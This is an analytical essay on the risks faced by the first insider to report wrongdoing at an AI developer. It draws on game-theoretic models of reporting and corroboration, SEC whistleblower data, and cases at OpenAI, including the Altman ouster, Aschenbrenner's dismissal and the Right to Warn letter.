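# Protecting the First Insider to Report Wrongdoing at an AI Developer, Before Anyone Else Confirms It

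## What problem does the first reporter face?

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger that one knows about from working inside an organisation. A first reporter does this before anyone else has, without knowing whether others will confirm the report. Confirmation, or corroboration, can come from another person or from records such as logs and messages. The first-mover disadvantage is the extra risk of reporting first rather than joining an existing report.

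The problem matters at companies that develop AI because outsiders see little of the work. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that often only the people who helped build a model can spot its risks. There is little research on how these employees decide whether to speak up. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, has invited staff at six large developers to answer a survey on barriers to speaking up and has promised to report the results. For now, the best analysis comes from research on other kinds of misconduct, especially sexual harassment.

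Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, tests a new model for dangerous capabilities such as planning cyberattacks, and one test comes out badly. The company then publishes a safety report on the model that leaves out the bad result. Four employees know this: the engineer who ran the test, a colleague who checked the analysis, the manager of their team, and the editor who put the report together. The engineer is considering speaking up, but the other three have said nothing, and the engineer does not know what they think.

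### Two reasons to wait

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) gives two reasons why someone willing to report second might be unwilling to report first. The paper is mainly about sexual harassment at universities, but it extends the argument to whistleblowing in companies and government.

A lone accuser is easier to discredit and to punish. With a single complaint, an investigator has one person's word against another's, and the accused can claim the accuser is lying or imagining things. That gets harder with each further complaint. But the first accuser can't count on further complaints, because other victims may not exist or may not dare to come forward. Even if others do come forward, the first accuser may suffer more than they do.

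The other reason is that people are sometimes unsure whether what happened to them, or what they saw, was wrong. Ayres and Unkovic call this "wrongdoing uncertainty". Their example is a student whose professor hugs her for too long. She may not know whether it crossed a line, and she may feel differently once she hears that other students objected to the same thing. People are less likely to have this kind of doubt when the misconduct is blatant.

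Both reasons apply to the engineer. If the manager replies that the engineer misread the test, it is the engineer's judgement against that of someone more senior. The engineer may also wonder whether the omission was improper, since the manager might have thought the test was faulty, or a later run might have given a different result. Hearing the colleague who checked the analysis say "that should have been in there" would ease both worries.

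Ayres and Unkovic reason from theory and familiar cases, and they do not measure how much each motive contributes. They cite a survey by the American Association of University Women in which only 7% of students who had experienced harassment reported it to a school employee, and 35% told nobody. Students may keep quiet for many reasons besides the fear of being first, so the survey shows that silence is common but reveals little about its cause. The case of Jerry Sandusky, the American football coach who abused boys for years, is a closer illustration, because the full extent of the allegations came out only after one person had made some of them public.

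### The stag hunt

The simplest model of people who would all report together but not alone is the game economists call the stag hunt. Two hunters who can't communicate must each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who goes after it when the other hunts hares gets nothing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both hunting the stag or both hunting hares, because in either case neither hunter gains by switching alone.

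We can put the engineer and one colleague in the hunters' place. The numbers in this table are invented and show how good or bad each outcome is for the engineer, with silence set at zero.

| | Colleague backs the report | Colleague stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer reports | 2 | −8 |
| Engineer stays silent | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a probability *p* that the colleague will back the report. The expected value of reporting is then 2*p* − 8(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.8. More generally, if a joint report brings a gain *b* and a lone report a loss *c*, reporting is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds *c* / (*b* + *c*). An engineer who cares deeply about the omission has a larger *b*, and one with savings and another job offer has a smaller *c*, so both would report at a lower *p*. The game does not describe people who will report whatever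 the odds because they think it is right.

In a stag hunt, an engineer who felt sure the colleague would report would report too, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma each player does best by betraying the other no matter what the other does. The obstacle in the stag hunt is doubt about what the other person will do, so assurance can help even if it doesn't change what people want. Ayres and Unkovic propose providing that assurance through an information escrow, in which a third party holds each report and passes it on only when a matching one arrives.

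Ayres and Unkovic stress one way in which real reporting is harder than the hunt. Reports come one after another, so people can wait for somebody else to report and then join at lower risk. Economists compare this to hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe, each wanting another to dive first in case there is a killer whale in the water. If they all wait, none of them eats. But a first report can also encourage others, so the engineer should ask how likely the colleague is to follow a report, which may be higher than the chance of the colleague speaking up unprompted.

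Harassment victims also often don't know who the other victims are, or whether there are any. The engineer, by contrast, knows exactly which three people could confirm the omission, but asking them is risky. If one of them mentions the conversation to the manager, the engineer becomes a known critic before reporting anything.

Many employees of AI companies have shared views in private that few of them voiced in public. *Gambling with our lives* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, one colleague wrote in a group chat that it was what they had all been saying. Some employees remain cautious even when many others speak up with them. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. A copy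 of the list of signatories made on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them from people who withheld their names. Signing a general statement is also much less dangerous than reporting one's own employer for a particular omission.

### What is different at an AI developer

A first reporter on a small team has fewer people who could back them. Suppose each person who knows about a problem has a 10% chance of backing the first reporter, and that they decide independently. With twenty people, the chance that at least one will is about 88%. With three, as in the example, it is about 27%. The real figure for three close colleagues might well be higher, since they know and perhaps trust each other. It might also be lower, because the manager is one of the three and has influence over the colleague who checked the analysis.

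Equity, the company shares that make up part of many employees' pay, can also discourage reporting. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticise the company or disclose information about it, or else lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold note that the promise did not change the law, so another developer could propose similar terms. They think courts might refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can still deter people. The stakes have risen since then, as both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning in September 2026 to sell shares to the public within a year, according to The Irish Times. The engineer's colleagues hold shares too, which gives them a reason to stay quiet when the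 engineer looks to them for support.

A first reporter also risks being fired for breaking confidentiality rules, because describing a problem at an AI developer usually means describing confidential work. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, and the employees said that was a pretext. An outsider will struggle to tell whether such a dismissal was for leaking or for speaking up.

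Punishment can also take milder forms than dismissal. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* quotes one insider who said to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels. Another did not know the company's procedure well and felt uncomfortable asking about it. AIWI chose which insiders to quote, so these two remarks cannot show how common such fears are.

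Lastly, the conduct may break no law. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in their 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn" that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical close to the four-person example, in which a company finds in an internal test that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, releases it behind weak safeguards, and misrepresents the test results in public. In 2025 they judged the illegality of this "highly uncertain" and doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal recourse. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has narrowed the gap by protecting some AI whistleblowers.

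A company can promise more than the law requires. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, lists concerns that a policy might cover, including discrepancies between public claims and internal practices like the one that worries the engineer. But AIWI warns that an employee who reports a breach of the company's own safety policy may have no right to protection unless the company's whistleblowing policy includes one that the employee can enforce. The lack of a clear legal line also increases wrongdoing uncertainty. An accountant who finds a forged invoice knows that forgery is a crime, but the engineer has to decide whether a missing test result is a deception or a defensible editorial choice.

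### Accusing a person and reporting a decision

Much of the argument so far comes from harassment cases, where the report accuses a person and often rests on the accuser's word against theirs. The engineer could make that kind of report by saying "the manager hid a dangerous result." The engineer could also say "this test produced this result, and the published document does not include it." This report concerns a decision and a document, and anyone with access to the files can check it by comparing the test logs with the published text. Drafts and review comments may show when the result stopped appearing.

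Logs make a lone reporter more credible, because the engineer no longer needs a second person to establish the basic fact. Once an accusation is public, Ayres and Unkovic observe, investigators have to ask whether later accusers are copying it or reinterpreting old events in its light. That doubt doesn't apply to a log the system wrote months before the engineer spoke.

Records help less with the other difficulties. Logs show that a result is missing but may not show why, so the engineer may still be unsure whether anyone did wrong, even with complete records. The company controls the files and can cut off the engineer's access, and copying them in advance may breach the confidentiality rules. An engineer who is right can still be punished, because a manager can believe the report and still resent the person who made it. The two kinds of report are also hard to separate when very few people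 made the decision. If only the manager could have removed the result, a report about the document is in effect an accusation against the manager, who will probably take it as one.

### Where insiders report first

Most people who report to an authority appear to have raised the matter with their employer first. According to AIWI, three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, had done so. The SEC pays these awards to people whose information leads to successful enforcement.

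In its whistleblower report for the 2021 fiscal year, the SEC (2022) stated that about 60% of that year's award recipients were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or had "understood that their supervisor or relevant compliance personnel knew of the violations". The 75% figure applies only to insiders, so the share of all recipients could be as low as about 45%. Both figures also include people who made no internal report because they believed that the company already knew.

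The broad finding still looks sound for the people it covers. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) collects the corresponding figures from every annual report since 2014, which range from over 75% to about 85%. For fiscal years 2014 and 2020, the SEC's wording covered only people who had raised the matter internally, and the share was still about four-fifths. The SEC stopped publishing the number with its report for 2022, without explanation, and its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) also omits it.

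These figures cover only tips that led to sanctions of more than $1 million. They leave out employees whose company fixed the problem after an internal report, and employees who gave up. They also do not show how many of the recipients were first reporters. The evidence from AI and technology companies is less formal but consistent with these figures. AIWI found in its collection of case studies that most people raised their concerns internally first, and usually went outside after that had failed.

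The engineer will most likely start by talking to someone inside the company, and the obvious choice is the manager, who is one of the four. This is close to the situation in the second half of the SEC's wording, where the supervisor already knows. The engineer can skip the conversation as pointless, or have it and become the only person on record as objecting.

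## What happened when insiders at AI developers spoke up, alone or together?

Most of what the public knows about insiders raising concerns at AI developers is about one company, OpenAI. Much of the detail came out only because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company. His case, which went to trial in spring 2026, was mainly about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, but the people behind the November 2023 attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, also answered lawyers' questions under oath.

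### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

The board removed Altman after two senior executives had criticised him to its members. The earliest written complaint came from one of them, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from 30 September 2022, apparently given to Altman, in which Murati listed her objections to his management. She wrote that constant panic about projects and goals was causing chaos, and she asked him to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear about them from others. Murati thus seems to have complained first to Altman himself, as the engineer in the four-person example might complain first to the manager.

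The other executive was Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, chief scientist and board member. In testimony on 1 October 2025, partly reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it was not feasible until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Then several directors left in quick succession. At the trial he added that he had discussed the idea with Murati "for a long time", according to a wire report on the website of the radio station 97.9 WEVE. So Sutskever already had a sympathetic colleague, which the engineer lacks, and he still waited until the people who would receive his report had changed.

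Sutskever then spoke to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send the memo to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also sent the board a memo criticising Greg Brockman, the company's president.

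Two executives and dozens of pages supported this report, but the two executives were not independent sources. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He also repeated a story about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run. Murati had told him the story after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. Some of his claims were first-hand, including that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

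At least one of the claims should have been easy to check. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Futurism reports that Murati later said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Company records should show whether a model went to that board. But Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and in 2025 he still did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He said he had since learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

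On 16 November 2023 four directors, including Sutskever, signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Toner later testified that the two executives' concerns had materially advanced the board's own. She said the board acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on a single cause (Fortune, 2026).

The board then lost its support within days. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported on 20 November, in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, that he "deeply regrets" his role. He has since said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

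Toner said Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the decision. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and feared that the company would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

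The two versions are compatible. Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman in 2026, and Sutskever told the lawyers that he had learned no facts that changed his view of the safety review episode. Both withdrew support for the dismissal without taking back their evidence. A first reporter who is counting on a colleague should find out what the colleague would support, because someone willing to confirm the facts may still refuse to defend what the board does with them.

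Secrecy protected Sutskever and Murati while the directors deliberated, but it probably made things worse, because hundreds of colleagues had to choose sides with little evidence. The public announcement said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the old board removed him because it had lost trust in him, not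 because of concerns about product safety. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors at the same time.

Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and said he had a vision that suited a new company better. Murati left that September (Fortune, 2024). The jury in Musk's case sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case concerned the company's charitable mission, so we can't infer from the verdict whether Altman misled his executives.

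### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, had much less power than Sutskever or Murati. He worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before, arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, and most of them called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent the memo to a couple of board members.

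By Aschenbrenner's account, the directors then pressed the company's leaders about security, the leaders were very unhappy with him, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for going to the board. Patel suggested, as a possible defence of the company, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. Aschenbrenner said he was probably not at his most diplomatic. Still, the board's job is to oversee the company's leaders, so its members were entitled to read the memo.

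OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He says that before the dismissal, a company lawyer asked him about his views on AI, whether his team was loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis, when he was one of the few employees who did not sign the letter supporting Altman. The company told staff that he had leaked information. He says the "leak" was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, which he describes as normal practice at the time. He also says the company told him it was firing him instead of warning him again because of the earlier warning over the security memo.

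OpenAI denies the link. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying that the company appreciated his concerns but they "did not lead to his separation". CryptoSlate quotes her as adding that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. This seems to conflict with his account, in which he was already an employee and had written the memo weeks before the incident, unless they meant different incidents.

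The breach that Bourgeois was discussing has independent support. Two people told The New York Times that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. They said executives told employees but decided not to tell the public. Their account was published in July 2024, after Aschenbrenner had lost his job, and it isn't evidence of why he lost it. His account of the dismissal rests mostly on his own word. The written warning and any notes from the final meeting would be much better evidence.

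Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the news of the dismissal, described him as an ally of Sutskever and reported that OpenAI had dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks at the same time. The company might have been punishing the first researcher for his memo, enforcing its confidentiality rules, removing someone from the losing side of the board crisis, or acting from more than one of these motives.

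Aschenbrenner also turned down nearly $1 million in equity because he did not want to sign the company's exit agreement. He later started a hedge fund, which Fortune (2025) put at $1.5 billion. Few people who lose a job over an internal memo can expect anything similar, so his later success is a poor guide to what the engineer would risk.

### From one refusal to a joint letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, resigned in April 2024. He said he had gradually lost trust that the company's leaders would handle human-level AI responsibly. The exit terms at the time required him to sign the non-disparagement agreement to keep his shares. He refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

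The agreement was unusually effective at preventing corroboration. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement broke its terms. Anyone who signed could neither complain about it nor confirm somebody else's complaint without breaching it, whether or not a court would have enforced it. Kokotajlo could speak because he had accepted the possible loss.

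Much of the confirmation came from documents instead. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's reply to the first report, in which he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. Windows Central reports that Vox, the news site that had published Piper's report, then obtained documents with Altman's signature that allowed the company to take shares back. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept. OpenAI's promise not to enforce the terms may also have spared Kokotajlo the loss, though he could not have known that when he refused.

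In June 2024 he joined twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing the "Right to Warn" letter. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who gave their names, only one still worked at either company. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related concerns, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important. It had announced an anonymous hotline three months earlier.

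The letter accused no individual of a particular act. That probably made it easier to sign as a group, since nobody had to reveal confidential work or prove a specific claim. But it also left little for an investigator to check. The technology newsletter Platformer titled its article *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The group did get political attention, and Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of the US Congress, cited the New York Times report on the group in a letter to Altman.

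### A dismissal with two explanations

The January 2026 case concerned a plan that was already public. Altman had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" allowing sexual content, and Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it. In early January the company dismissed her after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex.

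The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes the fired executive's statement to the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false". According to TechSpot, OpenAI says her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, calls the affair "shady", but the reported facts do not establish that the stated reason was a pretext.

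Beiermeister did not need a colleague to confirm that the company was planning an adult mode, but the claim against her does need corroboration. The man who complained may also have been a first reporter with nobody to back him up. If so, he was as entitled to a fair hearing and protection from retaliation as an engineer worried about a safety report. Beiermeister also had a right to answer his complaint.

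A company that had found discrimination and a company that was using the complaint as an excuse would probably give the press the same explanation. To tell which happened, it would help to know whether the complaint came before her objections, how OpenAI treated others who opposed the product, and whether it had dismissed executives over similar complaints when they had not criticised anything.

### Did speaking up together help?

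At first sight, insiders who spoke up together fared better than those who spoke up alone. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister, who seem to have acted mostly alone. Sutskever and Murati, who had each other's support, stayed for another six and ten months respectively before resigning.

But Sutskever was a cofounder with a vote on the board, and Murati ran much of the company's technical work. Both had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return before he came back, which may have protected them more than acting as a pair did. The "Right to Warn" signatories are also a poor comparison, because nearly all of them had either left their companies or withheld their names, so the companies had few identifiable employees to punish.

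At least one insider at another developer, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, also left before speaking. Resigning first removes the threat of dismissal, but the person loses access to records that might prove their claim and can no longer press for a correction from inside.

The largest joint action in any of these cases was a letter supporting the chief executive, Altman, and calling for his return. Employees could see that hundreds of others were signing, so each new signature carried less risk, as in a stag hunt, where cooperating is safer when others are expected to cooperate. But the number of signatures also made the few who disagreed more conspicuous if they didn't sign. Aschenbrenner said he was pressured to sign, and that the company's lawyer later asked what he had been doing that weekend.

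These cases can't be used to estimate the rate of retaliation, because how a case ended affected whether it became public. In an invented example, 100 employees each report a concern alone, and their companies fire five of them. If four of those five go to the press, and only one of the other 95 does, the public sees five cases and four firings. The apparent rate is 80%, but the true rate is 5%.

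The error can also go the other way. Insiders who settle and promise to keep quiet drop out of the record, and OpenAI's old exit terms were written to have that effect. Like the SEC's award figures, the cases also leave out insiders who gave up or got the problem fixed.

They can't show that OpenAI treats critics worse than its competitors do, either. OpenAI has been the best-known AI company since 2022, its leadership crisis happened in public, and Musk's suit forced its executives to hand over messages and answer questions. Insiders elsewhere have raised concerns with less publicity, including a group at Microsoft helped by the nonprofit Psst. The evidence about why OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees in autumn 2026 is inside the company, as it is in Aschenbrenner's case.

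## How much does one report prove, and why do people wait for a second?

Suppose the engineer tells a board member that the published safety report leaves out a dangerous test result, and nobody else has said anything. How far the board member should believe this depends on how many times more likely people are to make such an accusation if it is true than if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio.

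The likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds. If the board member thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of such an omission, the odds were 1 to 9. A report with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

Authorities often want more than one report before they act. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) recounts that the state attorney general told a man who accused Jerry Sandusky in 2008 that the authorities needed more victims before they could charge him. A rule like that gives people a reason to wait for someone else to report. It also affects how much each report proves, because true and false accusers may not wait equally often.

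### A model of true and false accusers

Lee and Suen wrote about sexual misconduct, which often leaves no physical evidence. In their model the accused is either guilty or innocent. A guilty person may harm one victim in each of two periods. An innocent person may instead run into somebody with a grudge in each period, who is tempted to make a false accusation. The rules are the same for both kinds of accuser:

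- An accuser gains 1 if the authority punishes the accused.
- Reporting costs somewhere between 0 and 1. The cost differs from person to person, with every value equally likely, and only the accuser knows it.
- Gains and costs that come a period later count for less, according to a discount factor.
- Reports are public, and the authority acts only when it has two.

The cost includes retaliation, exposure and the strain of an investigation. Lee and Suen cite a 1984 study of 86 state workers, 62% of whom said their employers retaliated after they responded to harassment. In reality, victims and false accusers may well differ in what they stand to gain or lose, but the model gives them identical incentives to test whether reports can still be informative.

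A true victim and a false accuser differ only in what they expect. The victim thinks another victim exists with probability *p*, and the accuser thinks another false accuser exists with a smaller probability *q*. Lee gives the reason in the American Economic Association's *Breaking the silence* (2020): "Sexual crimes tend to be repeated." An innocent person who makes an enemy by accident has no similar tendency to make another.

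A victim who has seen no other report, and does not know whether they are the earlier or the later victim, can report at once or wait. If they wait and another report appears, they will join it, because a second report guarantees action and the gain from that is never smaller than what they lose by reporting. If no other report appears, they will stay silent for good, because one report achieves nothing.

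A victim can wait for another to report first and then join in, so each victim is less willing to go first when the others are more willing. This free-riding should be worse when another victim is likely to exist.

But reporting at once also encourages reports from people who would never have gone first. A later victim who sees the report will follow it, and so will an earlier victim who had kept quiet. Lee and Suen call this the encouragement effect, and it too is stronger when another victim is likely to exist. They prove that it outweighs free-riding as long as the authority needs two reports. Waiting helps only if another victim exists and is willing to lead, while reporting helps whenever another victim exists, because everyone in this model is willing to follow.

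Since true victims think another accuser is likelier, they report at once more often than false accusers do. (An escrow that keeps reports sealed until they match takes away this encouragement along with the reason to wait.)

### Working out the numbers

Let *p* be 0.3, *q* be 0.1 and the discount factor δ be 0.8. If *a* is the probability that a true victim reports at once, Lee and Suen's condition for equilibrium simplifies to

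2*a* = *p*(1 + δ)(1 − *a* + *a*²)

With *p* = 0.3 this gives *a* ≈ 0.223. Replacing *p* with *q* gives the probability for false accusers, *b* ≈ 0.083. So about 22% of true victims and 8% of false accusers report at once.

The 22% comes from comparing the value of reporting now with the value of waiting. For a victim who has seen no report, there is a 72% chance that no other victim exists, a 16% chance that one will come later, and a 12% chance that an earlier one stayed silent. Reporting now is worth 0.8 if there is a later victim and 1 if there is an earlier one, for an average of about 0.24. Waiting is worth less than 0.03. The victim therefore reports if what they would lose by reporting is below about 0.22. Most victims who hold back do so because a lone report would probably be wasted, and free-riding explains only a little of the silence.

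How much a report proves depends on how common the two kinds of potential accuser are, as well as on how each behaves. Suppose a guilty person is as likely to have a victim as an innocent person is to have an enemy willing to lie. The existence of an accusation then proves nothing by itself, and all the evidence comes from who chooses to report and when.

For a single prompt report, the ratio is roughly *a*/*b*, or 2.7. The exact figure is 2.6, because the lack of any earlier report counts slightly against guilt. For two prompt reports, the ratio is (*p*/*q*) × (*a*/*b*), or about 8.1. If one of the two people kept quiet at first and joined later, we multiply by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*), which lowers the ratio to about 6.8.

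| What the authority has seen | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt, starting from 10% | The same, if true accusers are three times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt report, just arrived | 2.6 | 22% | 46% |
| One prompt report, then a further period of silence | 2.1 | 19% | 41% |
| One prompt report and one late one | 6.8 | 43% | 69% |
| Two prompt reports | 8.1 | 47% | 73% |

The last column assumes that a guilty person is three times as likely to have a victim as an innocent person is to have a potential false accuser, which triples every ratio. This assumption matters more than anything else in the table, and it cannot be derived from the model. The ratios also depend heavily on the gap between *p* and *q*. If *q* were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the ratio would be only 1.4 for one report and 2.1 for two prompt reports.

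People behave as the model describes only if the authority would act on two reports but not on one. With a 10% starting point and equally common accusers, the authority's threshold for acting must be a probability of guilt between about 21% and 43%. An authority that requires guilt to be more likely than not would meet this condition in the last column but not in the one before it.

### What the two-report rule costs

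The table shows why an authority might wait for a second report, but the rule is very lenient. With the same *p*, *q* and δ, Lee and Suen's formulas imply that 93% of guilty people who have harmed at least one victim escape. Most of them had only one victim, so no second report was possible. Among innocent people with at least one potential false accuser, the authority wrongly punishes about 0.8%.

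Acting on one report would catch many more of the guilty, but it would also change who reports. Nobody would need a second report to back up their own, so the only reason left to hold back would be the hope that someone else will report. True victims would hold back more often because they think it likelier that someone else will. With our numbers, 78% of true victims and 93% of false accusers would report at once. One report would have a ratio of 0.78, so it would count slightly against guilt.

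Under the two-report rule, a lone report still raises the probability of wrongdoing from 10% to 22%. In this model, a lone report is credible partly because it has little chance of success. The result depends on true and false accusers being equally common. If true accusers are much more common, a single report remains good evidence under either rule.

### Late reports

People are often suspicious of accusers who speak up only after somebody else has. In the model, that suspicion is slightly justified, because about 92% of false accusers wait, compared with 78% of true victims. But a late second report still raises the probability from 22% to 43%, nearly as much as a prompt one, which would have raised it to 47%.

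A late second report can weaken the case, though only in odd circumstances. Lee and Suen give an example with *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, where the ratio is 1.07 for one prompt report and 0.99 for a prompt report followed by a late one. When another accuser almost certainly exists, most people with a true story go first, so having waited looks worse.

Ignoring late reports would be a mistake even for an authority that wants only the best evidence. Lee and Suen also solve the case in which the authority counts only prompt reports. With our numbers, the share of true victims who report at once then drops from 22% to 12%, because an early report can no longer lead people who had kept quiet to come forward. Two prompt reports would be slightly more convincing, with a ratio of about 9.2, but the authority would see them less often.

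If the colleague who checked the analysis says nothing for a month and then confirms the omission after the engineer has reported it, the board should still treat that as substantial confirmation. The model also leaves out innocent reasons for delay. An employee may be waiting for shares to vest or for a new job to start, which has little bearing on whether the account is true.

### An offender who plans around the rule

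The argument so far depends on *p* being larger than *q*. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) describes a situation in which the opposite holds and the evidence nearly disappears.

In the basic version, a potential offender has two opportunities to commit an offence, and a different person would be the only witness to each. The offender decides how many offences to commit. The witnesses then decide, at the same time and without consulting each other, whether to accuse. They want offenders to be punished, they suffer retaliation if their accusation fails, and they may privately like the accused or hold a grudge. A judge convicts if it is probable enough that the accused committed at least one offence. The punishment is severe compared with what the offender gains.

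Pei and Strulovici's argument runs as follows:

1. The judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse. If one accusation could be enough, two would make conviction certain, and with so severe a punishment nobody would offend. But a judge who knew that nobody offends would have no reason to convict.
2. One accusation is therefore harmless to the offender and two are dangerous, so the offender never commits both offences.
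3. A witness who has seen an offence can work out that the other witness saw nothing. A witness who has seen nothing thinks that the other may have seen something.
4. Accusations succeed only in pairs, so a true accuser expects less support than a false one.

To put numbers on the third step, suppose the offender commits one offence half the time and none otherwise, and is equally likely to choose either opportunity. A witness who saw an offence then knows that the other witness did not, while one who saw nothing thinks there is a one in three chance that the other saw an offence.

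True witnesses still accuse a little more often than false ones, because they want the offender punished. But as the punishment grows, this difference shrinks to nothing, and the likelihood ratio of even two accusations approaches 1. Offenders then have less to fear from reports, so offences become common. If there is only one opportunity and one witness, a single accusation instead becomes very strong evidence as the punishment grows, and offences become rare. Adding a second witness makes accusations very weak evidence, and adding more makes them weaker still, even though each witness accuses more often.

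Pei and Strulovici consider two remedies. The first is for the judge to ask whether each offence is probable enough on its own. Accusers then no longer need each other, and their reports are informative again. But somebody 49.5% likely to have committed each of two offences, and 99% likely to have committed one of them, would go free, while somebody 51% likely to have committed a single offence would be punished. The second remedy is a milder punishment. For some intermediate punishments, the offender commits either both offences or none, so a witness who saw one expects support from another witness. Offences then become rarer, but each offender commits more of them.

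### Which assumption reverses the result

In Lee and Suen's model, seeing an offence is a sign that there are more other witnesses, because the offender can't or won't stop, but in Pei and Strulovici's it is a sign that there are fewer, because the offender limits the offences to keep the accusations below the number that leads to conviction.

Lee and Suen find that true victims report more readily than false accusers even when the offender chooses when to offend. Their offender always commits a first offence, since one report is harmless to him, so a later victim knows that an earlier one exists. The result reverses when the offender stops after one offence, which he does only if the punishment is severe enough.

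Habitual harassers and calculating embezzlers probably differ in this respect. An investigator looking at a single accused person could ask whether the conduct looks habitual or deliberately limited.

### Several witnesses to one event

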